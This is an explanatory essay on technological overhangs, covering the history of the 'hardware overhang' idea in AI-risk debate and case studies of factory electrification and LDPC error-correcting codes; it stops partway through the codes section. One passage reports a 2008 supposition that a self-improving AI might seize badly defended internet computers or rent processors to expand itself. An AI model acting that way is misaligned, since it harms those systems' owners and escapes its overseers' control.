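# Technological overhang: when a capability becomes worth using before people notice

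## What an overhang is and where the idea came from

A technological overhang is value that existing means could deliver but that few or no people use yet. An overhang often arises when costs fall. People look at a method while it is expensive, correctly conclude that it isn't worth using, and move on. Later, some ingredient becomes cheap for unrelated reasons, but people keep their old judgement because they have no reason to reconsider it.

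The word "overhang" comes from writing on artificial intelligence, where it has appeared since at least 2008, mostly to describe computing power that accumulates while programmers lack the software to use it well. The pattern can also occur without computers. Factory owners and telephone companies have left valuable capabilities unused too, some of them for decades.

### Four dates and two lags

Measuring an overhang requires four dates. The ready date is when someone first shows that the capability works, at whatever expense. The cost-change date is when the capability first becomes worth more than it costs to use. The recognition date is when a second, independent group first commits money or work because it has seen the value. The last is the date of general use, when the capability has become the usual choice for the people it can serve.

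The recognition date depends on a second group because inventors nearly always believe in their own inventions, and on a commitment because people can praise an invention without risking anything. This strict test excludes anyone who saw the value clearly but could not raise the money, so the date tends to fall somewhat late.

The recognition lag is the time from the cost-change date to the recognition date, and the adoption lag is the time from the recognition date to general use. The two need different explanations. During an adoption lag, people know about the value, but old equipment, contracts, habits or laws delay them. During a recognition lag, nobody outside the inventor's circle is acting, and one possible reason is that they haven't noticed the value. People who complain that the world was slow to adopt an invention usually combine the two lags, and often also count the years before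 the cost-change date, when ignoring the invention was the right decision.

Cost is also rarely a single number. A method's cost structure describes which inputs are expensive, which are cheap, and whether the user pays for each one once or at every use. A change in cost structure may make a method better than its alternatives as well as affordable. For example, a procedure that needs millions of multiplications is a poor choice for clerks with pencils. Once multiplication costs almost nothing, the same procedure may be the best available, because extra multiplications improve its answers but don't improve those of procedures that need fewer. This is a cost inversion, in which a change in costs turns a feature that used to be an expense into an advantage.

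A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. To train it, a computer works through many examples and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the computation used once, to make the model. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

### An invented example

Suppose each use of a method is worth 10 to its user. In year 0, its ready date, one use costs 100, and the cost halves every two years. The cost in year *t* is then 100 × 2^(−*t*/2), which reaches 10 when *t* is 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6. The method is worth using from then on, but nobody looks at it again until year 12.

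| Year | Cost of one use | Value divided by cost | Uses that a budget of 100 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 6.6 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 6.25 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.13 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 12 | 1.56 | 6.4 | 64 |

On the day of discovery, the method is worth 6.4 times what it costs. If it comes into general use 20 years after the first demonstration, the first 6.6 years of that delay are no loss to anyone, the next 5.4 are recognition lag, and the last 8 are adoption lag.

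At the cost-change date, value and cost are equal, so the ratio of value to cost is 1. The ratio doubles each time the cost halves. With a recognition lag of *L* years and a halving time of *d* years, the ratio at recognition is 2^(*L*/*d*). Here that is 2^(5.4/2), or about 6.4. The halving time matters as much as the lag. With the same 5.4-year lag, the ratio would be about 41 if the cost halved every year, but only about 1.4 if it halved every ten years.

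This is why a longer lag makes a larger jump. If someone had been watching in year 6.6, the first users would have barely broken even, and use would have spread gradually as the price fell. When nobody is watching, the price falls just as smoothly, but people respond to it all at once. The gain on a single use can never exceed 10, however long the wait, but the number of uses a given budget buys keeps growing. A budget that buys 10 uses in year 6.6 buys 64 in year 12.

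This example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the sixty-fourth use is worth as much as the first, which is seldom true for long. The second is that the cost keeps falling while nobody uses the method. Many products get cheaper only because firms make more of them, and the cost of a neglected product of that sort would stay at 100. We should therefore expect large overhangs mainly where the expensive ingredient has other customers whose purchases bring its price down, as computer chips do.

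### The idea before 2008, and the first uses of the phrase

The idea of an overhang is older than the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) reasoned that devising the software for a thinking machine would probably take many false starts. If so, such machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain. Vinge expected the change to be abrupt because clever machines would design cleverer ones, and he did not attribute any of this to the spare computing power. Nobody could say how much spare power there would be. He reports that at a workshop in 1992, some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion.

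The spare power became the point in November 2008, in an online debate about how suddenly machines might overtake people. The economist Robin Hanson had sketched a future of brain emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains. Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, expected the first successful project to make its emulations much cheaper at first and then to find further savings hard to come by, with competitors perhaps a year behind. Carl Shulman, then a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, replied on the same day with a small model. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) he let *s* stand for the knowledge a project has accumulated, in researcher-years, *h* for its hardware, and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

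d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

where *e* depends on *s* because a project that knows more writes more efficient emulations. Take the simplest case, in which *e* rises in proportion to *s*. Knowledge then grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to *h*, and a project with ten times the hardware doubles its knowledge in a tenth of the time. If *e* rises more steeply than *s*, growth outruns any exponential. Shulman's conclusion was that the return on better software scales with the hardware on which it can run. With little hardware, diminishing returns may swallow each improvement; with a great deal of it, improvements feed one another.

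Hanson thought this rested on a mistake about costs, because a firm that uses its emulated engineers on its own designs gives up the fees it could have earned by hiring them out, and so gets no discount on research. Shulman answered that if only one firm knows how to make cheap emulations, it gets far more research for its money than anyone else can. They did not settle the question. Idle hardware makes a jump possible, but whether one project or the whole world makes it depends on who can get access to the hardware and who knows what to run on it.

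The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the debate, used the phrase "hardware overhang" in a post early that December. He didn't define it, so either his readers already knew it or he thought its meaning was obvious. He had three kinds of untapped resource in mind, and he called the simplest a resource bonanza. An AI that is improving itself very slowly on a thousand processors might take over badly defended computers on the internet, or rent more processors. He supposed that ten thousand times the computing power might make the AI only ten times as effective, but every later improvement would then run on the larger base, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction without any change in the physics.

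He considered the speed of the chips themselves a subtler example. Processors of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, and nobody knew how to turn that difference into faster thought. The subtlest item on his list, which he mentioned last and in a single sentence, was people's failure to make efficient use of experimental data they had already gathered. It is also the closest to the general definition of an overhang, because the data exist, somebody has paid for them, and using them doesn't have to involve a machine.

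### The argument of 2010: early AI and late AI

In October 2010, Shulman and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg developed the idea into an argument at a philosophy and computing conference in Munich. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), begins with a forecast by several well-known researchers that cheap hardware will exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, that the software for human-level AI will follow within about two decades of that, and that human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060. Critics had usually disputed the second step, because faster hardware does not by itself provide the software for human-level AI.

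The two authors asked what follows if the critics are right. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, gives the reasoning, which goes in these steps:

1. More hardware makes a given AI more effective. It can run faster, or in a larger version, or as many copies working at once.
2. Human-level AI needs both sufficient hardware and the right software, and one of them will be the last to arrive.
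3. If hardware arrives last, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as some project can afford a big enough machine, and it will fill that machine. Hardly any power is left for further copies, so what happens next can go no faster than hardware grows.
4. If software arrives last, hardware will have gone on improving well past the sufficient level. On the day the software works there is power to spare for many copies, or for much faster ones.
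5. So an early arrival should be gradual at the start and a late one sudden. A late but smooth arrival is hard to argue for coherently.

Under Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip manufacture, the computing power a dollar buys has roughly doubled every two years. If the software comes twenty years after the hardware for one human-level AI becomes affordable, then by the rule from the invented example, the same money will run 2^(20/2), or about a thousand, such AIs.

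The conclusion gave people who doubted that AI would come soon a reason to worry more, though they tended to be relaxed about it. Sandberg thought a breakthrough after long disappointment would catch most societies unprepared, with strong temptations to rush and little time to make the systems safe. Institutions would have little incentive to guard for decades against something that looked unlikely. The remedies he could think of were to attack the software problem sooner, to push brain emulation ahead so that it arrived while hardware was still scarce, or to slow Moore's law, which he did not expect anyone to agree to.

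The argument's evidence that software was the bottleneck was rough but fair for its day. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a matching rise in machine intelligence. Sandberg attributed this to work that has to be done in sequence, so that ten thousand people researching for one year probably cannot achieve more than a thousand people researching for ten. But he also granted that better hardware had improved chess programs, computer vision and the use of large datasets. To that extent, better hardware helps researchers find the software, and the two arrival dates in step 2 are not independent. If researchers use all the hardware they can get in their search, a thousandfold surplus will not build up.

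Step 3 has a different weakness, which is easier to see now than it was in 2010. It doesn't distinguish between the computation needed to build an AI and the computation needed to run one. When training takes far more computation than inference, the chips a developer used to train a model can run a great many copies of it once training ends. Surplus hardware then appears even if software was never late. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar point in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The report claims that soon after AI can do AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. So the 2010 argument gives a good reason to expect a jump when software comes late, but a much weaker reason to expect no jump when software comes early.

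### Into general circulation, 2011 to 2014

The phrase spread quickly. Wood (2011), in *Future technology*, reports a talk in which Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, told a British audience that each year without the right algorithm adds to a massive hardware overhang, so the first AI would probably run on a machine several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon covered the same mechanism in a 2012 survey chapter. In *Why we need friendly AI*, written for general readers of philosophy, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) gave the "computing overhang" and self-improvement as the two reasons why control might pass abruptly from people to machines.

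By then the term had a second meaning. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, dates largely from October 2012. It defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example, from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, is a benchmark production-planning problem that became 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the other 43,000. The example shows how much room for improvement an algorithm can leave, though this gain built up over fifteen years rather than suddenly.

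Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea its widest readership and added a second kind of overhang. Bostrom treated the speed at which a machine's intelligence improves as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", his word for how strongly a system resists improvement. Overhangs lower recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his two examples. A project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and a system able to read might quickly absorb what civilisation has already written. Bostrom called this store of writing a content overhang. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he argues in a later chapter that faster progress in hardware means a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so a faster intelligence explosion afterwards.

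Some readers reasonably doubted that anyone would reach human-level AI with such easy gains still untouched. They argued that buying more hardware takes no special insight, and that a machine would surely have read most of the internet on its way to becoming intelligent. One possible answer was that the ability to read might come all at once, so that weaker systems could get nothing from the text. The doubters have turned out to be right about content. Developers trained large language models on much of the public internet from early on, and that training is a large part of what made the models capable. An overhang lasts only as long as the resource is hard to use or people do not think of using it.

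### What people mean by it now

In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), AI strategy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the term had stopped being useful. He had heard researchers use several definitions, and the friends he asked gave different ones too. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this was worthless as a concept because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the definition is meaningless unless it specifies the methods. He advised people to drop the term or define it each time. A commenter replied that one can still sensibly ask whether AI is an easy insight or two away from needing far less computing power than the largest training runs to date, even if nobody can measure how close it is.

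The main meanings in circulation are these:

- When the software for powerful AI arrives, enough hardware to run many copies already exists. This is the sense of 2010, and AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, from a group that studies AI forecasts, uses it too. In the opposite case the software comes first, and powerful AI begins as something expensive and rare.
- New algorithms can get far more out of existing hardware than the old ones did, as in the wiki entry of 2012.
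- Enough hardware for human-level AI exists somewhere in the world today.
- Developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger. This was Stein-Perlman's own candidate for a standard definition.
- The first human-level AI makes poor use of its computing power, and a better design could soon get much more intelligence out of the same amount.
- People have been able to build something for quite a while and have not done so because nobody realised it was possible, which is how Andy Jones defined an AI overhang in 2020.

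From here on, hardware overhang, or compute overhang, means that more computing power is available than an AI method needs or uses, so use can jump once someone finds the method or comes to believe in it. In the 2010 argument, the software does not exist yet, so the machines cannot deliver the value. The recognition lag is zero because nobody is overlooking anything. In Jones's case, everything needed is already available, but people do not yet believe in the method. Only this second case is an overhang in the general sense, with a recognition lag that one can try to date.

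A capability overhang is the gap between what an existing AI model can do and what its makers or users get from it. In 2026, OpenAI used the phrase for the gap on the users' side. Makers close the gap on their side largely through elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools or further training that bring out what a model can do. Until someone has done that work, a model's measured performance is only a lower bound on its ability.

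## Electric motors in factories, 1880s to 1920s

Electric motors first drove factory machines in the United States in about 1883, but manufacturers did not get most of the benefit until the 1920s. In the 1880s, most factory owners thought of the motor as a substitute for the steam engine and did not see what else it could do. This is the usual explanation for the whole forty-year delay, but it explains the later decades poorly, because by then engineers openly discussed the motor's other advantages and many owners had good financial reasons to wait.

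### Power from shafts and belts

In a steam-driven factory, a single large engine usually turned the line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter, parallel countershafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs this system from the writings of engineers and factory managers of the time.

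Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, so materials often travelled back and forth across the building. Belts passed between floors through holes in the ceiling. Fire could spread through these holes, so owners of large plants often paid for enclosed belt towers to contain it. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and friction in the shafting consumed between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. When the engine or a line shaft broke down, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory.

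Shafts and belts also caused smaller problems. A large plant might have thousands of drip oilers, which workers filled every day, and belts that stretched and needed shortening. The belts blocked the light, kept greasy dust in the air and left no room for overhead cranes. An owner who expected to expand had to install oversized shafting from the start or replace it later.

### From one motor to many

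Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first ran machinery on it a year later. The earliest motors usually had less than one horsepower, too little for most factory work. In 1885 Frank Sprague, a former employee of Edison, introduced larger and more reliable motors, and by late 1886 about 250 of them, some as large as 15 horsepower, were running in American cities. Edison's company encouraged buyers because people used electric light mostly at night, so it could supply motors during the day at little extra cost. This spare daytime capacity was a small overhang, which the company noticed almost at once. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electrification Perspectives* (2017) quotes a March 1888 article in the popular magazine *Scribner's*, in which Franklin Pope explained that lighting wires could also deliver power, usually for no more than 8 or 10 cents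 per horsepower-hour.

Most early buyers put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors in the basement replaced the engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. This arrangement, called electric line shaft drive, suited mills near a river, because a wire could bring power from a dam some distance away. It changed nothing on the factory floor and saved money only in some places. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell told an audience in Philadelphia that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for anyone who needed a little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel. Steam was still cheaper for large plants.

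In the same year another engineer, H. C. Spaulding, complained that manufacturers were overlooking a better use. He proposed dividing the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. By early 1892 General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had such a system, with 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 separate shops. In 1893 one of the company's salesmen, S. B. Paine, offered a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, 17 motors on the ceiling in place of a few large ones. The owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive they received.

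With group drive, a manager could shut down one department while the others kept working, and could run each department's shafts in any direction. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building, a shape that would have been very awkward to power by belt. Group drive also cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even the largest of these savings lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

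The last step was unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor and eliminates line shafts. A few manufacturers adopted it before 1900.

### Why a motor for every machine looked wasteful

In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines. Suppose ten machines each need 5 horsepower at full effort but seldom reach it at the same moment. One 8-horsepower motor might be enough for the whole group, while ten separate motors would need 50 horsepower in total, because each must meet its own machine's peak. According to Devine, separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of a shared one. Anyone replacing a steam engine with unit drive would therefore have paid for a great deal of idle capacity.

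The idle capacity cost money to buy but used no electricity, and it made every machine independent of the others. If a motor failed, only one machine stopped. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without enlarging its building. Cranes could travel overhead, and workers could carry power tools to a large workpiece instead of hauling it to a machine. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) adds that manufacturers could spread production along a single storey, so that materials flowed through the plant faster and more reliably.

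In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers had told him driving machines with electric motors raised output by 20 to 30 percent in many factories, and by more in some, without extra space, machines or staff. S. M. Vauclain of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. These reports came from satisfied customers at engineering meetings, and they probably overstate the typical gain. Still, even a few percent more output would have been worth more than all the coal a factory could save.

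In this cost inversion, the spare motor capacity that had counted as waste in a comparison with the steam engine became a necessary expense of a better factory, and that expense was falling. Westinghouse began to sell Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor in 1892. It was smaller, simpler and much cheaper than a direct-current motor of the same power, and it made no sparks, which mattered in cotton mills full of lint. Its speed was hard to vary, but this became less important after 1900 as manufacturers turned to specialised machines that did one job at a nearly constant speed. Steam turbines and longer power lines also lowered the cost of electricity from central stations. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) found strong evidence that the prices of both electricity and electric motors fell rapidly.

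### Electrification and productivity in figures

Devine took the electric share of factory power from census data and the productivity figures from the economist John Kendrick. Both productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 set to 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
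| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1919 and by about 5.6 percent a year over the next decade. The change in capital use is more surprising. After forty years of needing more and more capital for each unit of output, American manufacturers needed much less in the 1920s, even though they roughly doubled their electric motor capacity per unit of capital. If the extra motors had been wasted, output per unit of capital should have kept falling.

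Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined. David and Wright report that in American manufacturing it grew by less than one percent a year for about three decades and then by more than five percent a year from 1919 to 1929. The acceleration reached 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so its cause must have been something most industries shared.

Electrification and changes in the labour market may both help explain why factory productivity grew faster in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Higher wages gave managers another reason to reorganise. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) looked for a precedent for the slow effect of computers on productivity, and linked about half of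 the acceleration to the growth in motor capacity. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) puts the range in the literature at between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth. These estimates assume that motors caused the gains that accompanied them, but new buildings and better management arrived at the same time and may have caused some of those gains.

### The four dates

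The case contains two capabilities, a motor that replaces the steam engine and a motor on each machine, and they have different dates.

| | Motor in place of the engine | Motor on each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ready date | 1883 | 1890s |
| Cost-change date | about 1885 for small users, later for large plants | about 1900 for the best-placed factories, about 1914 to 1917 for many others |
| Recognition date | 1886 at the latest | 1901 at the latest |
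| General use | about 1919 | 1920s |

The recognition dates are fairly secure because Sprague's customers had committed money by 1886, and Baldwin and the Government Printing Office by 1901. The dates for general use are less certain because nobody kept statistics on how factories distributed their power. Devine infers from engineering debates, machine designs and the supply of electricity that unit drive became the most common form only after World War I. In 1926 F. H. Penney, a General Electric engineer, still recommended group drive for many purposes, though he thought individual motors predominated in new installations.

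The cost-change date for unit drive is the hardest to determine because it differed from factory to factory. A locomotive works that moved heavy parts all day and generated its own current could profit from unit drive by about 1900. An ordinary manufacturer needed cheap electricity from a utility, and David and Wright date the substantial fall in utilities' rates to 1914–1917. Factories bought the current for 36 percent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 percent by 1919.

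Given these dates, the recognition lag was close to zero for both capabilities, and the adoption lag for unit drive was 20 years or more. Thousands of other owners might still have overlooked the motor's value for years, because a recognition date marks only when the first outsiders acted.

### Whether owners were right to wait

Some manufacturers clearly overlooked the main benefit of electric motors at first. Until the 1890s most regarded electricity as a convenient way to bring power to the building. An engineer at Crocker-Wheeler, a motor maker, recalled that his company had won many customers by promising to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60 percent, and that the customers then found other savings that nobody had promised. Those other savings mattered more, and customers discovered them by using the motors. Specialists recognized the benefit fairly soon. From 1895 to 1904 engineers debated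 group and unit drive at meetings of their technical societies, where manufacturers also reported their results.

People can also know about a better method without having a reason to switch to it. David and Wright argue that the pace before the 1920s was slow largely because replacing a serviceable plant was unprofitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steam-driven mill costs 90 a year to run and is already paid for. A new electric mill would cost 81 a year to run plus 15 a year to finance, or 96 in total, so the owner should keep the old mill. Someone building from scratch must pay the 15 either way, so they should choose electricity at 96 over steam at 105, even though they know the same facts as the first owner. The first owner should switch only when repairs raise the cost of running the old mill above 96, or when cheaper power and motors bring the total for a new one below 90.

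If this is what held owners back, new factories should have chosen electricity well before old ones converted. Damron checked this using reports on 714 cotton mills that North Carolina manufacturers filed with the state between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. New mills adopted electricity earlier than the industry as a whole, and after 1915 they overwhelmingly started out electric.

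Nineteen of the 136 mills that opened after 1919 did not use electricity. Three of those had moved into an existing factory, five were in towns where no other mill had electricity, and one belonged to a firm that already ran a steam-powered mill. Even if the owners of the other ten failed to see the value of electricity, they accounted for only 7 percent of the new mills.

Among existing mills, the order of conversion also followed costs. Large mills converted sooner than small ones, probably because they could spread the fixed expense over more output. Steam-powered mills converted sooner than water-powered ones, which already had cheap power. A mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would convert. If the timing had depended on how alert managers were, the better-run mills would probably have converted first.

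Access to power and capital also affected whether factories used electricity. In other North Carolina industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use it than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories in between were not. Corporations used electricity far more often than partnerships or individual owners did, mainly because they were in different industries and had more capital.

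Damron followed the same mills over time and found that those that electrified raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent, compared with mills that did not. These gains make waiting to electrify look like a larger loss, but a mill that merely added motors to its old equipment could not count on them. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about a tenth more per worker than mills without any, while those that combined it with steam or water produced only about one percent more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because this second comparison is between different mills, better management may explain part of the difference, but it suggests that an owner had to rebuild or rearrange most of the factory to get the full gain.

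There is no record of what each conversion would have cost, so Damron cannot show that any particular owner was right to wait. His evidence also comes from a young and growing industry. In Massachusetts, where the cotton industry was older, purchased electricity supplied 41 percent of the mills' power in 1929, compared with 77 percent in North Carolina. We would expect this gap if old plants held owners back, but older firms may also have been more reluctant to change.

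Britain's electricity industry remained fragmented until Parliament created a central board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. British factories then electrified quickly and had roughly caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. The arrival of cheap power explains much of this. But David and Wright point out that British firms could also copy a well-developed technology without repeating the Americans' mistakes, which implies that some of the American delay was time spent learning.

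Much of that learning was done by people who already knew that motors were valuable and were working out how to use them. In 1901 toolmakers were still building most machines for belts and pulleys, and even in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for unit drive. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and designing and installing the systems for free, because a factory that bought motors without such help might gain little from them. Failure to see the value of motors was widespread mainly in the first ten years or so, when steam was still cheaper for most large plants and their owners lost little by overlooking the alternative. After 1901, when the benefits were in print and the first outside firms had paid for them, old plants, expensive power and unsuitable machines slowed adoption far more than inattention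 did.

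## Gallager's error-correcting codes, 1960 to 1996

Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes add extra bits to a digital message so that a receiver can repair errors caused by noise. Robert Gallager invented them in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1960. Very few people worked on them for the next 35 years, but today they protect data in satellite television, Wi-Fi and 5G phone networks. Old factories explain much of the slow spread of electric motors, but coding theorists had no old equipment to protect, and finding better codes was their job. Computing was too expensive for Gallager's method for part of those 35 years, and experts seem to have overlooked it for the rest.

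### Sending bits through noise

Radio links, telephone lines and disks corrupt some of the bits they carry or store. The simplest protection is repetition. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the receiver can correct one error in each group of three, but the message takes three times as long to send. A code's rate is the number of message bits divided by the number of transmitted bits, in this case 1/3. More repetition makes uncorrected errors rarer, but the rate falls towards zero.

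In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that reliability doesn't require this sacrifice. Every channel has a capacity, now also called the Shannon limit. At any rate below it, a long enough code can make errors as rare as the sender likes, and at rates above it no code can. For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability *p*, the capacity is

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

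If the channel flips 11 percent of the bits, *C* is almost exactly 0.5, so the sender needs about one extra bit for each message bit. For radio links, engineers usually measure how much more signal power a code needs than the theoretical minimum, and they express this gap in decibels (dB). A gap of 3 dB means about twice the minimum power, and a gap of 1 dB means about 26 percent more.

Shannon's proof shows that most long codes chosen at random are good, but it gives no practical way to decode them. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) explains that a receiver that compares the incoming signal with every possible message of *k* bits needs about 2^*k* computations. No computer could ever finish this for a message of 250 bits. Coding theorists therefore needed codes that were structured enough to decode but random enough to perform well.

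### A sparse set of checks

A parity check is a rule that a set of bits must contain an even number of ones. If noise flips one bit in the set, the check fails. A parity-check code is a list of such rules, and the sender transmits only blocks that satisfy all of them. The list can be a matrix with a column for each bit and a row for each check, where a one means that the check includes the bit.

In *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, Gallager (1962) required this matrix to be sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. In his notation, an (*n*, *j*, *k*) code has blocks of *n* bits, with each bit in *j* checks and *k* bits in each check. The rate is at least 1 − *j*/*k*. His (504, 3, 6) code has 252 checks and a rate of about 1/2, and only 1,512 of the 127,008 entries in its matrix are ones. A computer placed the ones at random, except that no two checks could share more than one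 bit.

The decoder works like this:

1. It starts with the probability that each bit is a one, judging only by the received signal.
2. For each check and each bit in it, it calculates what the other bits in the check imply. If the others contain an odd number of ones, this bit should be a one.
3. For each bit, it combines the starting probability with the evidence from all of the bit's checks.
4. It passes the new estimates back to the checks and repeats steps 2 and 3 until every check holds or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

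In step 2 the other bits are themselves uncertain. If their probabilities of being ones are *P*₁ to *P*ₘ, the probability that they contain an even number of ones is

½ [1 + (1 − 2*P*₁)(1 − 2*P*₂) … (1 − 2*P*ₘ)]

When the decoder passes an estimate to a check in step 4, it leaves out the evidence that came from that check, because otherwise it would count that evidence twice. In an interview with MIT News, the coding theorist David Forney compared the danger to a rumour mill, where people who keep hearing a rumour from the same few friends may come to believe it.

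### Correcting one error by hand

A simple code arranges nine bits in a three-by-three square and requires every row and column to contain an even number of ones. This gives six checks of three bits, with each bit in two checks. (Gallager's codes put each bit in at least three checks, which makes long codes much stronger.) The sender transmits the rows 101, 110 and 011. Noise flips the centre bit, so the receiver gets 101, 100 and 011, and the checks on the middle row and column fail.

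If the channel flips one bit in ten, the odds that any received bit is right are 9 to 1 before the receiver looks at the checks. The other two bits in a check imply the correct value if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, matching the formula above. The odds are therefore 0.82 to 0.18, or about 4.56 to 1, so a satisfied check multiplies the odds that the received bit is right by about 4.56, and a failed check divides them by the same factor.

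| Bits | Their two checks | Odds that the received value is right |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | both fail | 9 ÷ 4.56 ÷ 4.56 = 0.43 |
| The four next to the centre | one fails, one holds | 9 × 4.56 ÷ 4.56 = 9 |
| The four corners | both hold | 9 × 4.56 × 4.56 = 187 |

Only the centre bit is more likely wrong than right. The decoder flips it, all six checks hold, and it stops after one round.

A longer block usually contains many errors, and the first round may correct only some of them. Those corrections make the evidence about neighbouring bits more reliable, so the next round can correct others. The work per bit in each round doesn't depend on block length, and Gallager showed that the average number of rounds grows extremely slowly with length. This makes long blocks practical, and any code needs them to approach Shannon's limit.

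### Why it looked impractical

Gallager ran his decoder on an IBM 7090 mainframe, which took about 0.1 seconds per round for blocks of about 500 bits. In his tests of the (504, 3, 6) code, most successful decodings took between 9 and 19 rounds. At 20 rounds, a block takes two seconds and yields 252 message bits, so the mainframe could decode only 126 per second.

Memory was another difficulty. The decoder must keep the whole block until the last round, along with a separate estimate for each 1 in the matrix. The (504, 3, 6) code needs only 1,512 estimates, but a block of 13,000 bits, about the shortest in the main tests of the 1990s, needs about 39,000. The main memory of a 7090 held about 32,000 words.

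The scarcity of computer time also limited the evidence. Gallager could test only short blocks in heavy noise, where failures were common enough to count. In one test, the decoder repaired 974 of 1,000 blocks with 32 errors each. He knew of no other code of that rate that could correct so many errors with a reasonable amount of computation. But when he reduced the number of errors, the failure rate did not fall as quickly as he had hoped. He later told MIT News that he had some inkling of how good the codes were but also suspected that they might not be.

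Rival codes suited the hardware much better. Reed–Solomon codes, published in 1960, treat groups of bits as single symbols and use algebra to locate the wrong ones. In a convolutional code, each transmitted bit depends on the last few message bits. Andrew Viterbi's 1967 method decodes convolutional codes as the signal arrives, keeping the best candidate message for each possible state of the encoder, often 64 in all. Around 1970, the company Linkabit built a Viterbi decoder that filled a rack and ran at 2 million bits per second. By about 1975, it had a fairly cheap chip. For the 1977 Voyager mission, engineers combined a convolutional code with a Reed–Solomon code. Such a combination, called a concatenated code, came within about 2.5 dB of Shannon's limit.

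Codex, a company founded in 1962 around codes by Gallager and James Massey, had access to LDPC codes but, according to Costello and Forney, never seriously considered implementing them. It sold hundreds of simpler decoders instead, which was sensible when a mainframe could decode LDPC codes at only 126 bits per second.

### Tanner, turbo codes and the rediscovery

Michael Tanner, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, generalised Gallager's idea in *A Recursive Approach to Low Complexity Codes* (1981), a paper that coding theorists also largely forgot. He drew a code as a graph, with one node for each bit, one for each check, and a line connecting each check to the bits it includes. He pointed out that a decoder that repeats a simple operation at every node suits parallel circuits on large chips, and he thought such codes might compete with convolutional codes.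 His worked examples included codes of 28 and 49 bits, which are far too short to come near Shannon's limit.

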